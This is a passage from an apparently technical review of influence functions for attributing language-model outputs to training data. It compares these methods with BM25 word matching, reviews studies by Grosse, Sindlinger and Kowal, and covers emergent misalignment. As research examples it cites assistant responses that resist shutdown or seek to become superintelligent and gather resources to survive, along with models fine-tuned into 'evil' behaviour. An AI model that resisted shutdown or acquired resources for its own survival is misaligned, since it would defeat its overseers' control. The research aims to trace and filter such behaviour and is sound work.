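The perfect scores on functions are less impressive than they look, because each function has its own answer token, which its documents repeat several times and each of its distractors contains only once. A program that counted that token would also rank the right documents first. The repaired scores may work in much the same way, since answer tokens were about 5 to 11 times as common among the ten highest-scoring positions as in the documents as a whole. Counting would not solve the sorting task, because every document there mentions both Cedar and Birch. The best repaired method found only about half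 the right documents in that task.

### Removing the documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues also tested the log-odds repair on the 2022 benchmark of real facts. They fine-tuned a small version of mT5 on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. The benchmark labels 11,522 examples as supporting those facts. For each method, they removed the same number of top-ranked examples and retrained the model. Models retrained on all the data answered 86 per cent of the questions correctly. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each removal.

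| Examples removed | Usual score | Log-odds | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC's choices | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| TRAK's choices | 8 | 40 | – |
| Gradient similarity's choices | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| BM25's choices | 15 | – | – |
| All the labelled examples | 9 | – | – |

Deleting every example labelled as supporting the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. BM25's choices included 76 per cent of those examples, and EK-FAC's included 28 per cent after both repairs, yet removing EK-FAC's choices lowered accuracy three times as much as removing BM25's. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced the TRAK method, used the same benchmark, and Yu and colleagues report that it found a similar mismatch between retrieval results and retraining results.

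The model must therefore have had other ways to reach most of the answers. Removing the examples chosen by the log-odds methods also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces, by 8 to 15 points, but barely changed accuracy on facts with different relations. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the removed examples had taught the model what answers to a certain kind of question look like. This explains only part of the drop in accuracy on the 50 chosen facts, which was about three times as large.

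These results support the claim that word matching is usually better than influence functions at finding supporting documents, at least when the documents share distinctive names with the query. But they also show that such a test is a poor measure of which training examples caused the model's answer, because a method can score badly by giving high ranks to examples that affect the answer without stating it.

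### Missing shared words and preferring them

BM25's success on the made-up functions also complicates the claim of syntactic bias. Each query contains a function name that appears only in the right documents, yet most gradient methods failed to match the query to those documents. They may still rely too much on other words, such as the answer or the phrase "the output of".

The distractors come closer to testing whether a method ranks documents by wording rather than meaning, because they share the query's format but concern a different function. With the usual scores, gradient methods ranked a function's document above one of its distractors 30 to 50 per cent of the time; chance would give 50 per cent. BM25 did so 99 per cent of the time. RepSim, which compares activations at the last token, almost never did.

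The result appears to confirm a bias toward format, but EK-FAC's failure was also partly a bias toward short texts. The distractors are about 12 tokens long, while the real documents average about 240, and the usual score is an average over tokens. When Yu and colleagues summed the token scores instead, EK-FAC's recall with distractors rose from 0.06 to 0.44.

A more specific cause of TRAK's fall to zero is that it multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability the model gives the document's tokens. With 50 functions, this weight was about 0.18 for distractors and 0.008 for the functions' documents, which the model had nearly memorised. Removing the weight raised TRAK's recall from 0.01 to 0.85 with one document per function, but recall stayed at zero with 50 documents, so the weight was not TRAK's only problem.

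The distractors may also have had a real influence on the answer. Training on "The output of g7(31) is v7" could make "v7" more likely after any sentence that begins "The output of", including the query. Models trained without distractors answered more accurately, so the model doesn't need them to learn the functions. But distractors could still affect individual answers in a model trained on them, in which case their high influence scores would be partly correct.

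Jiao and colleagues ran another test with distractors, this time to see whether influence scores could find harmful training data. They mixed 70 harmful examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture. EK-FAC ranked the harmful examples almost perfectly, with an average precision of 1.00. When the researchers added 100 examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, EK-FAC's average precision fell to 0.37. A method that ranked both groups above everything else but could not tell them apart would score about 70/170, or 0.41. Wildguard is a model trained to detect harmful text, and its average precision fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

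The refusals resemble the harmful examples in subject as well as style, so this result doesn't establish a preference for wording in particular. It does show that influence scores can fail to distinguish responses with opposite meanings when the requests are similar. For the shutdown query, the same error could rank a story about a computer that agrees to be switched off close to one about a computer that refuses.

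## What the top-ranked examples share with the query

Few studies have counted the words that top-ranked training examples share with the query, although doing so is easy. Early work on classifiers mostly counted a different kind of overlap, and the best-known study of large language models relied on people reading the texts. More recent experiments with small models give better measurements, mainly for grammar and facts.

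### Overlap inside a training example

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Models often learn the shortcut of answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words.

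Han and colleagues reasoned that if BERT used this shortcut on a test pair, the most influential training pairs should also contain two sentences that share many words. They therefore measured word overlap between the premise and hypothesis of each training pair, not between the training pair and the test pair. In one test pair, the premise was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis was "The secretary encouraged the manager". One of the most supportive training pairs shared no words with this test pair but had "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis.

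The influential pairs in this study resembled the test pair in how their two sentences were related, which a word search would miss. Kowal and colleagues cite the study for the finding that test inputs share many words with their most influential examples, but this measurement does not show this overlap.

The pattern was also stronger where the shortcut mattered more. Han and colleagues fitted a curve to the overlap and influence of the training pairs. The curve has a coefficient that rises when high overlap is concentrated at the two extremes of influence. This coefficient averaged about 0.0033 for test pairs from HANS, a test set in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and 0.00065 for ordinary test pairs.

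*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of overlap to compare attribution methods. For HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly classified as entailment, the table gives the average overlap between premise and hypothesis in the ten training pairs that each method ranked highest.

| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Random training pairs | 0.40 |
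| Similarity of BERT's activations, dot product | 0.44 |
| Similarity of BERT's activations, cosine | 0.56 |
| Gradient similarity, dot product | 0.44 |
| Gradient similarity, cosine | 0.56 |
| Influence functions | 0.44 |
| Influence functions, normalised | 0.56 |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that similarity methods tend to find more overlap than gradient methods, but the table shows that the difference depends on normalisation. Methods of both kinds score 0.56 with it and 0.44 without it.

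The two kinds of method almost have to match mathematically here, because the researchers used only the gradients of BERT's last layer. For a single prediction, the token-pair sum has only one term, so the cosine similarity of two gradients is the cosine similarity of the activations times the cosine similarity of the errors. With only two possible answers, the errors point in either the same direction or opposite directions, so their similarity is 1 or −1, and comparing gradients is the same as comparing activations except for the sign.

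### Words shared with the test input

In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues looked at words that training examples shared with the test input. For each test input, they used gradients to find the word that most supported BERT's prediction. They averaged the influence of the training examples that contained this word and had the predicted label.

In sentiment analysis, where the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative, training examples containing a word that mattered more to the prediction generally had more influence than those containing a word that mattered less. The trend was reversed in natural language inference, probably because a word like "dreadful" is evidence of a bad review wherever it appears, while a word in a premise matters only in relation to the hypothesis.

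They also deleted one word from the test input and ranked the training examples again. The table shows how much of the top 0.1 per cent stayed the same.

| Deleted word | Sentiment analysis | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the prediction | 65% | 46% |
| Middling | 84% | 79% |
| Most opposed to the prediction | 76% | 33% |

A single word can change most of the top-ranked examples, even in a task where sharing an important word doesn't raise influence. In natural language inference, deleting a word can change whether one sentence implies the other, so a new ranking doesn't necessarily mean the old one was superficial.

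### From shared phrases to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues compared pretrained language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For the shutdown query, the 20 most influential texts for the smallest model all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little or nothing to do with its subject. The top texts for the largest model shared few tokens with the query but had a related theme. In one, a spaceship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. In another, a man dying of thirst in the desert encounters a snake.

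Other queries showed the same contrast. These are examples of highly influential texts for the smallest and largest models:

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment about parody that contains "a race to the bottom", as the response does | An article on designing goals for AI agents |
| An assistant jokes that Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada | A post about the band Nickelback, which the response mentions | A satire about Brexit |
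| A sum about selling clips | A legal document about clips in a lift accident | A worked example about average numbers of friends |
| An unfinished binary search program with meaningless variable names | A text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search program in another programming language |

In the Bieber case, the top 50 texts for the smallest model all contained keywords from the query. The top 50 for the largest model included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures.

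Simple factual queries were an exception. For the inflation query, whose answer is "the Consumer Price Index", the top texts for both models contained the key terms. Grosse and colleagues report that the top 100 texts for such queries often contained the information needed to answer them, regardless of model size.

Famous quotations were another exception. For six queries that a model could complete from memory, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top texts always included the exact passage. The shared words are almost certainly the source of the response. These queries also help check the shutdown result, because they show that a large model's ranking places copied text near the top when the search includes it.

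The evidence for the trend is limited because Grosse and colleagues chose the queries and judged the resemblance by reading, without counting shared words. They asked crowdworkers to read the top texts for seven queries, and the workers found most of the texts relevant. But this doesn't rule out word overlap, since a text on the same subject as the query will usually share words with it.

When choosing examples, the researchers also skipped texts that got nearly all their influence from a few tokens. They marked these as spurious because such texts often looked irrelevant, but they say they don't know whether the influence was real or an error in the calculation. This rule might remove a text that matches the query on one rare word, so the examples from the largest model may make its rankings look more abstract than they are.

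The comparison may also be unfair to the smallest model. All the AI assistant's responses came from a model larger than any of the four, so the smallest model's scores measure which texts would make it more likely to produce a response it might never have written itself. If it assigned very low probability to words such as "Nickelback" in this context, the gradients from those words would be large and could dominate the score. The Nickelback post had a score of 2.57 for the smallest model, while the Brexit satire had a score of 0.096 for the largest.

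### Influence across languages

Translating the query gives a better test because it removes most of the shared words. For each model, Grosse and colleagues found the ten most influential English texts for two English queries, the shutdown query and "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and calculated how much the same English texts influenced the translations.

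The English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries for the smallest model, but their influence grew steadily with model size and was clear for the largest. Shared words can explain very little of this. The translated shutdown query kept the English labels "Human" and "Assistant", but the water query had no such labels and showed the same trend.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that influence becomes more abstract as models grow, but it covers only two queries and twenty texts per model. It also doesn't show which texts would rank highest for a Korean query, and Korean texts that share the query's words might still outrank every English one.

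*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* gives examples from a model with 2.8 billion parameters in which influence links "She" with the French "elle", and "objectives" with "goals" and "motives". These too are selected examples, but they suggest that influence can link different words with similar meanings in models far smaller than 52 billion parameters.

### Reversing the order of a sentence

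A text can also have a low influence score even when its words and meaning are nearly the same as the query's. Grosse and colleagues noticed that the top-ranked texts for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the presidency before the name. To test this, they wrote training sentences about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and calculated their influence on a query whose answer is the name.

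| Training sentence | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| States the fact in various wordings, with the name last | High |
| Describes the office but leaves out the name | Near zero |
| States the fact with the name first | Much lower |
| Keeps the name first but leaves out the office | About the same as with the office |

According to the paper's abstract, influence falls to near zero when the sentence is reversed. The reversed sentence actually kept some influence, but no more than Pfaff's name alone would give it, so the fact that Pfaff was president added nothing. A test with an invented chemical called gleem gave the same result.

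The effect also appeared in translation. When a query asked for a Mandarin translation of an English passage, most of the top 100 texts had English followed by Mandarin. One such text scored 0.116. Putting the Mandarin first cut its score to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

BM25 ignores word order and would give both versions of a sentence the same score, so word matching can't produce this pattern. The earlier comparison of token pairs offers an explanation. At the important position in the query, the model has just processed the text about the presidency of Astrobia and predicts "Zorald". In the reversed sentence, it predicts "Zorald" before Astrobia has appeared, so its activations are different. Grosse and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that a model represents preceding words in its lower layers and upcoming words in its upper layers. Training on one order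 would therefore change different parameters from those the other order uses.

This is a strong dependence on form, though not a preference for shared words. It may accurately reflect what the model learns, if training on "Pfaff was the president" doesn't teach it to answer "Who was the president?" Grosse and colleagues leave this open, because a full training run might still teach the model to connect the two orders.

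### Which layers find abstract matches

The choice of layers can change the kind of text that ranks highest, even for the same model and query. Across 50 queries, influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly over the lower, middle and upper layers. Grosse and colleagues then reranked the 10,000 most influential texts for certain queries using only one third of the layers at a time.

In one of these queries, an assistant says it wants to become "super intelligent" and gather resources in order to "survive and thrive". When influence was computed from only the upper layers, the top-ranked text was about businesses that learn fast enough to "survive and thrive". With only the lower layers, it was about the dangers of fake video and contained the word "superintelligent". With only the middle layers, it was an essay explaining why a machine with a goal would want to protect its own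 existence.

The inflation query gave a similar result. The top texts from the lower and upper layers both contained "Consumer Price Index". The top text from the middle layers did not, but it described several other measures of the economy.

Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, programming and translation. The result for facts fits the finding that their top-ranked texts contain the query's key terms even in large models. Upper-layer scores depend more on the exact token the model must predict, and a simple fact usually has only one acceptable answer.

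### Recovering a known property

Reading the top-ranked texts can't show whether a method has missed better ones. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a property first. They trained one GPT-2 model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus minus the sentences with that property. They kept only queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so that the removed sentences were the likely source of the correct answer. They then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set.

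Some models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each score was the influence on a correct sentence minus the influence on an incorrect one. The table gives the results for the models with the most training data, using the best influence method in each case.

| Property | Correct and incorrect versions | Share of top ten with the property | BM25 |
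|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | Up to 30% | 100% |
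| Facts, openly licensed text | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is in Germany" | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | Up to 26% | Lower |

BM25 gets a perfect score on reflexives without using grammar. Subtracting the score for the "herself" sentence from the score for the "himself" sentence cancels every other word, so BM25 only has to find sentences that contain "himself". The same subtraction lowers BM25's score on facts because it cancels "Paris" and leaves only "France", so any sentence about France scores well. When the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone, BM25 did much better on facts.

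The results for grammar also show how often influence functions depend on exact words. Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked sentences with the right pattern contained the same key word as the query. For words that need a negative, about 30 per cent used a different one, such as "ever" where the query had "anymore", compared with 11 per cent for quantifiers and under 3 per cent for reflexives and questions. So when a query contained "himself", nearly all the matching sentences did too. The subtraction may be partly responsible, since a sentence with "herself" would also support the incorrect version.

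Most top-ranked sentences without the full pattern still contained part of it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself" because "his" also agrees with "boy". For reflexives, recovery was much higher in models trained on less text. Models trained on more text drew on a wider range of related sentences. This agrees with the trend Grosse and colleagues found, although the models here are far smaller and the amount of training data varied with model size.

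### Facts and reasoning

When the query stated a fact, the top-ranked sentences usually named only one of its two entities. In the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top ten did this, for example by mentioning Paris but not France, and only 19 per cent named both. Another 4 to 9 per cent expressed the same relation with a different answer, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany. Between 2 and 13 per cent contained a phrase like "capital of" but neither entity.

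This is lexical overlap, but it may not be a mistake. Sentences that name one entity are far more common than sentences that name both, so they would often appear in the top ten even if each had only a small advantage. Sindlinger and colleagues also removed many of them when they trained the second model. Along with the sentences that named both entities, they deleted those that named only one, unless that entity appeared at least 30,000 times. The second model's failure on a fact could therefore result from losing either kind of sentence.

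The filtered model still got many facts right despite the deletions. The full Wikipedia model answered correctly on about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported, and the filtered model failed on only 261 of those. For the rest, it may have relied on general associations or related facts. The retraining tests in fact tracing led to a similar conclusion.

Supporting documents don't necessarily rank higher when the model is larger. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a result from Ruis and colleagues (2025), who used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. A document supporting the queried fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

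Reasoning queries differ from factual ones because the most useful text may not contain the answer. A worked solution with other numbers can teach a model the method without sharing the query's answer. Ruis and colleagues state their conclusion in their title, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The results that Grosse and colleagues found for the sum about clips are consistent with this. The top-ranked text for the largest model solved a trigonometry problem that didn't mention clips and had a different answer. Searching for the answer's words would therefore be a worse test of attribution for reasoning than for facts.

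### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* examines which sentences teach a model a grammatical rule without containing the construction the rule governs. The Yale University researchers trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked the sentences by their influence on the model's preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones. They filtered out sentences containing the construction and kept the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus.

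They then deleted these sentences and trained the models again. For comparison, they deleted random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words, or the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. Deleting the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than deleting the random ones for every phenomenon in every model. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the influential sentences also reduced accuracy more than deleting BM25's choices.

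Deleting the indirect evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting the evidence for another phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3. The influential sentences therefore helped with the specific phenomenon, not just with English in general.

The influential sentences' average BM25 score against the queries was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random sentences, and about half that of the sentences ranked highest by BM25. To measure grammatical similarity, the researchers counted how many of the structural conditions for the construction each sentence met. In the 11 phenomena where this comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the conditions at 1.3 to 62 times the rate of the random sentences, with a median of 4.7.

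One query was a choice between "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". An influential sentence was "It is not positioned to compete with those products." It shares only the word "is" with the query, but "those" agrees in number with "products", as "this" does with "sketch".

This is good evidence that influence functions do more than match words, particularly because the researchers confirmed the influence by retraining. But BM25 scores don't cleanly separate shared words from shared structure. English grammar depends on common words such as "that", "those" and "themselves", and BM25 gives common words little weight, so two sentences could share the grammatical words that matter most and still get a low score.

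The ranking also has a broader scope than most attribution because it combines 307 to 462 sentence pairs for each phenomenon. A noun that appears in only one pair therefore has little effect on the total. Such incidental words would have more weight in a ranking for a single response. The 60,000th sentence on a list may also look quite different from the first ten, which are the ones people usually read.

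The size of the accuracy losses also calls for caution, because they were largest for phenomena the models had barely learned, such as one with an accuracy of only 31 per cent. In those cases, the deletion may have changed the models' responses to the artificial test sentences more than their grammatical ability.

### Agreement with word matching

Influence functions rank training documents differently from a word search, which suggests that they don't mostly measure shared words. Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement in a test on pairs of documents, and they also compared whole rankings of 1,000 random training documents for each model. The correlation between gradient methods and word-based methods was low, and so was agreement on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. The results changed little across models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

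Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found only a modest correlation between gradient methods and similarity methods, although they compared activations instead of words.

Low correlation is compatible with the finding that top-ranked texts often share words with the query. If ten of 1,000 documents contain a rare phrase from the query, influence functions could rank all ten first but order the other 990 completely differently from BM25, and the overall correlation would be close to zero. A random sample of 1,000 documents may also contain very few with any real connection to the query. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about the few texts at the top.

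### How overlap varies with size, task and method

These studies support a narrower claim than that influence functions are syntactically biased in general. In small language models, texts that share a phrase or a name with the query often have high influence, and the clearest examples come from long, unusual responses. In larger models, texts that share a theme with the query have more influence. The translation test is the best support for this trend, but most of the evidence comes from selected queries on one family of models.

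The query's task matters at least as much as size. For a quotation, the top-ranked examples should contain the same words, and for a simple fact they usually contain the same names. For a grammar query, they are sentences with related structures, although a single query about "himself" still retrieves mostly sentences that contain "himself". A count of shared words therefore means something different for each task, and an average over several tasks would hide most of the variation.

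The attribution method can change what the top-ranked examples share with the query, even when the model and query stay the same. For the inflation query, EK-FAC found far more texts with the key terms than gradient similarity did, and using only the middle layers produced a top text without the main phrase. In classifiers, normalising the gradients determined whether the top examples showed the shortcut.

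No study has yet used the same queries on small and large models, counted the words each query shares with its top-ranked texts, and compared those counts with the counts for other texts on the same subjects. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the overlap in a large model's top-ranked texts comes from the influence scores and how much arises because texts on the same subject tend to use the same words.

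## Attributing a behaviour instead of a single response

The influence formula works for any measurement that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. If the incidental words of one response distort the ranking of training examples, a researcher can keep the formula and measure something closer to the behaviour, such as an average over many responses, the difference between two responses, or the strength of a concept in the model's activations.

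### Averaging over differently worded queries

Suppose f₁ to f_K are the log-probabilities of K responses that all show the same behaviour in different words. Their average is also a valid measurement:

f̄ = (1/K)(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K)

The influence score is linear in the query's gradient, so a training text's score for the average of K queries is the average of its K separate scores. A researcher can therefore average the gradients first and treat the result as one query, which needs only one product with the inverse curvature matrix. Averaging reduces computation even more for the method in *MAGIC*, which needs computation in proportion to the number of queries, because a hundred responses averaged into one measurement count as a single query.

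Averaging helps because the behaviour contributes to every score, while the wording of a response contributes mainly to that response's score. In the earlier shutdown example, a story about a reluctant computer scored 1 because of the refusal, and a news report scored 3 because of the phrase "continue existing". If only one in ten differently worded refusals contains that phrase, the news report's average falls to 0.3, while the story's stays at 1. The news report has the higher average only if more than a third of the refusals contain the phrase.

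A search through millions of texts needs more queries than this suggests. Suppose that wording adds a random amount to each text's score for each query, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 25 queries reduces the standard deviation to 0.2. But the text with the highest score by chance, out of ten million, would still be about five standard deviations above the mean. Its score would be about 1, the same as the story's. Averaging a hundred queries would reduce it to about 0.5. This calculation assumes a bell curve, and real influence scores have more extreme values.

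Averaging can't remove the effect of wording that the queries share. If all hundred refusals begin "I cannot provide", that opening contributes to every score just as the refusal does. A shared format has the same effect, and Kim and colleagues found that format matters more to gradients than the task does. A hundred queries in one format may therefore mostly retrieve training examples in that format. Responses from a single model are also likely to share stylistic habits.

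A researcher therefore has to vary the wording and format deliberately. Translating some of the queries would help with a large model, where Grosse and colleagues found that influence carries over between languages. Scaling the gradients to equal length would also stop one response with very improbable words from dominating the average.

The best evidence for averaging comes from the Yale study of indirect grammatical evidence, which combined hundreds of sentence pairs for each rule and confirmed the resulting ranking by retraining. The study didn't compare that ranking with rankings from single pairs, so it doesn't show how much the averaging contributed.

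### Contrasting two nearly identical responses

Another way to remove incidental wording is to subtract it. Let y⁺ be the response and y⁻ an alternative that differs as little as possible except in the behaviour. The measurement becomes:

f = log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)

The model receives the same text and makes the same predictions for both responses until the first word that differs, so the tokens before that word cancel exactly. Later tokens cancel only approximately because they follow different text.

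The three equally likely words from earlier show the effect in the output layer. The output error was (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) for "ship" and (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) for "vessel", so the contrast between them is (−1, 1, 0). A training text that predicts "horse" has an error of (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). Its similarity to the query was −1/3 when the query was "ship" alone, but it is 0 with the contrast, so the unrelated word no longer affects the score.

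If the responses differ only in their last token, f is the difference between the two tokens' logits. Unlike the gradient of a log-probability, the gradient of f doesn't shrink as the model becomes certain of the right answer. This helps only with the query's gradient, and the training texts' gradients can still shrink.

The subtraction also gives more weight to the words that differ between the two responses. "I do not consent to being shut down" and "I consent to being shut down" differ only in "do not", so texts full of "do not" might now rank highly. Sindlinger and colleagues' test on reflexives had the same weakness, since BM25 got a perfect score just by finding "himself". Using many pairs would reduce the problem if the contrasting words varied from pair to pair, such as "I refuse" and "I agree" in one and "please don't" and "go ahead" in another.

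### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues stop measuring the response's probability altogether. Their method, Concept Influence, starts from a concept vector v, a direction in the model's internal activations that stands for a trait such as sycophancy. Let a(x) be the activations at one layer when the model processes text x. The measurement is how far they point in that direction:

f_v(x) = v · a(x)

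The score of training example z is then:

−∇f_v(x)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

This is the usual influence formula with a different query gradient. The curvature correction and the training example's gradient stay the same. A positive score means that extra weight on z would strengthen the concept's activation on x.

The method still needs a text x. Kowal and colleagues had another language model score the fine-tuned model's responses by how strongly each showed the trait, and used the highest-scoring ones as x. They used the same kind of query text for ordinary influence functions.

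The token-pair formula, which multiplies activation similarity by error similarity, suggests that this change can remove only part of the effect of shared wording. In the layer that produces a(x), Concept Influence replaces the query's output error with −v, so the words the response goes on to use no longer matter there. But x's wording still affects the activation similarity, so a training text with the same words as x could still get a higher score.

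### Two shortcuts

Concept Influence takes as much computation as ordinary influence functions because it needs a gradient for every training example. Kowal and colleagues use a series of approximations to derive two methods from it that need less computation.

1. Apply the chain rule to both gradients. The query's gradient becomes J_xᵀv, where the matrix J_x records how each activation on x changes with each parameter. The training gradient becomes J_zᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations. Parameters in later layers drop out because they can't affect a(x).
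2. Replace the inverse curvature matrix with the identity matrix. The score becomes −vᵀJ_xJ_zᵀg.
3. Replace J_xJ_zᵀ with the identity matrix too. The score becomes −v · g, which doesn't depend on x.
4. Replace −g, the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely, with a difference between two sets of activations. Write a(p, y) for the activations on the training prompt p followed by the training response y, and a(p, y′) for those on the same prompt followed by the model's own response y′. The result is the **projection difference**, v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)].
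5. Leave out the model's own response. The result is the **vector filter**, v · a(p, y).

Chen and colleagues had already used the projection difference with persona vectors, which are concept vectors for character traits. The derivation connects it loosely to influence functions. In a single linear layer, J_xJ_zᵀ equals the activation similarity between x and z times the identity matrix, so the third step discards this similarity, the factor through which x's wording could still raise the score. The fourth step replaces a gradient, which describes a tiny change, with the gap between two complete responses, and the derivation does not bound the resulting error.

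The two shortcuts can rank examples differently. Suppose one training response has a concept strength of 0.9 and the model's own response would have 0.8, while another has 0.5 and the model's own would have −0.2. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, by 0.9 to 0.5. The projection difference subtracts the model's own value and ranks the second higher, by 0.7 to 0.1, because training on the first would mostly teach the model to do what it already does.

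The table gives the time that each method took to score 1,000 examples.

| Method | What it computes for each training example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Gradient | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Gradient | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | A new response, and activations on both responses | 142 s |
| Vector filter | Activations on the training response | 57 s |

These times exclude fitting the curvature matrices, which only the first two methods need. However, much of the vector filter's twentyfold speed advantage probably comes from the software. Computing a text's gradient takes only about three times as many operations as processing the text, but the influence calculations handled one example at a time. A better-optimised gradient method might narrow the gap considerably.

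### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the four methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes, each mixed half and half with benign examples. In one mathematical mistake, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The response doubles 48 instead of halving it, which gives a total of 144.

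The researchers ranked the examples with each method, removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked, and retrained. A language model then rated the retrained model from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. Concept Influence separated harmful from benign examples better than ordinary influence functions did for both traits and on all four datasets. Training only on the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the whole mixture and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

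The shortcuts did well when the training examples were similar to the test questions. Both beat influence functions at finding the opinions and medical advice that made Qwen evil, and the projection difference was the best method for sycophancy on those two datasets. On mathematical mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions.

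This failure makes sense, because the vector filter measures whether a text displays the trait, and a wrong sum about clips contains nothing evil. Concept Influence instead estimates whether training on the text would strengthen the trait. The filter is a similarity method, like BM25, but it compares texts with a concept instead of a query.

A second experiment used OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees, 2 to 3 per cent of which is toxic. Kowal and colleagues ranked the English conversations by each method, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on those ranked safest, and measured the model's evil score and its ability to follow instructions over several turns.

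| Training data | Evil score | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All English conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5 per cent by vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The method that needed the least compute therefore gave the best result here. Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions on the smallest subsets, though the difference was within the margin of error, and better once the subset exceeded 10 per cent of the data. But all the evil scores were low, and they rose with the amount of training data, so some of the vector filter's benefit may come from training on less data.

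### Does it reduce syntactic bias?

The retraining results show that Concept Influence finds harmful fine-tuning examples better than influence functions do. Kowal and colleagues attribute the improvement to a bias in influence functions towards syntactic similarity, but they didn't measure that bias. They didn't count the words that top-ranked examples share with a query, either in their main experiments or in their appendix.

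The earlier papers they cite as evidence of the bias don't establish it either. Han and colleagues measured a different kind of overlap, Akyürek and colleagues didn't test full influence functions, and the poor performance Li and colleagues reported could have many causes besides shared wording.

Their direct evidence comes from one query, in which a fine-tuned model gives violent advice to someone who wants revenge. The model's response also mentions identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech laws. They grouped the training examples using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into features that are each active on only some texts. Ordinary influence functions ranked "legal terms", "tax relief" and "culinary experiences" among the most influential features, while Concept Influence ranked slavery, conspiracy theories and crime among them.

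The comparison suggests that ordinary influence functions picked up parts of the response unrelated to its malice. But these features describe subjects rather than shared words, and the response doesn't mention tax or food. Kowal and colleagues also report that the top feature for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top feature for influence functions. This ratio has no clear meaning, because influence functions estimate a change in the response's loss, while Concept Influence estimates a change in activation.

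They then removed all the examples that contained the most influential features and retrained. Concept Influence again had the larger effect on the evil score, especially when they removed 25 to 80 per cent of the data. This confirms that Concept Influence groups harmful examples more effectively, but leaves open whether the other method failed because of wording.

Another of their results counts against wording as the main cause. They averaged the gradients of the highest-scoring responses before computing influence, and found little difference between using one response and using five. If the incidental words of a single response were distorting the ranking, averaging five should have reduced the distortion by about half, provided the five were worded differently. The responses may have been too similar for that, or telling harmful examples from benign ones may not depend much on the wording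 of the query.

Concept Influence also uses more information. A concept vector usually summarises many labelled texts, while the influence functions in this comparison used at most five responses. A fairer comparison would average influence over as many varied responses as were used to build the vector, then count the words that each method's top examples share with the queries.

### Choosing the concept

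A researcher has to choose a concept before building a vector for it. This suits a known concern, such as sycophancy, but not an odd, unexplained response. If the assistant refused to be shut down, the vector for "evil" might not capture the cause, and a researcher who used a vector for "wanting to survive" would be assuming part of the answer.

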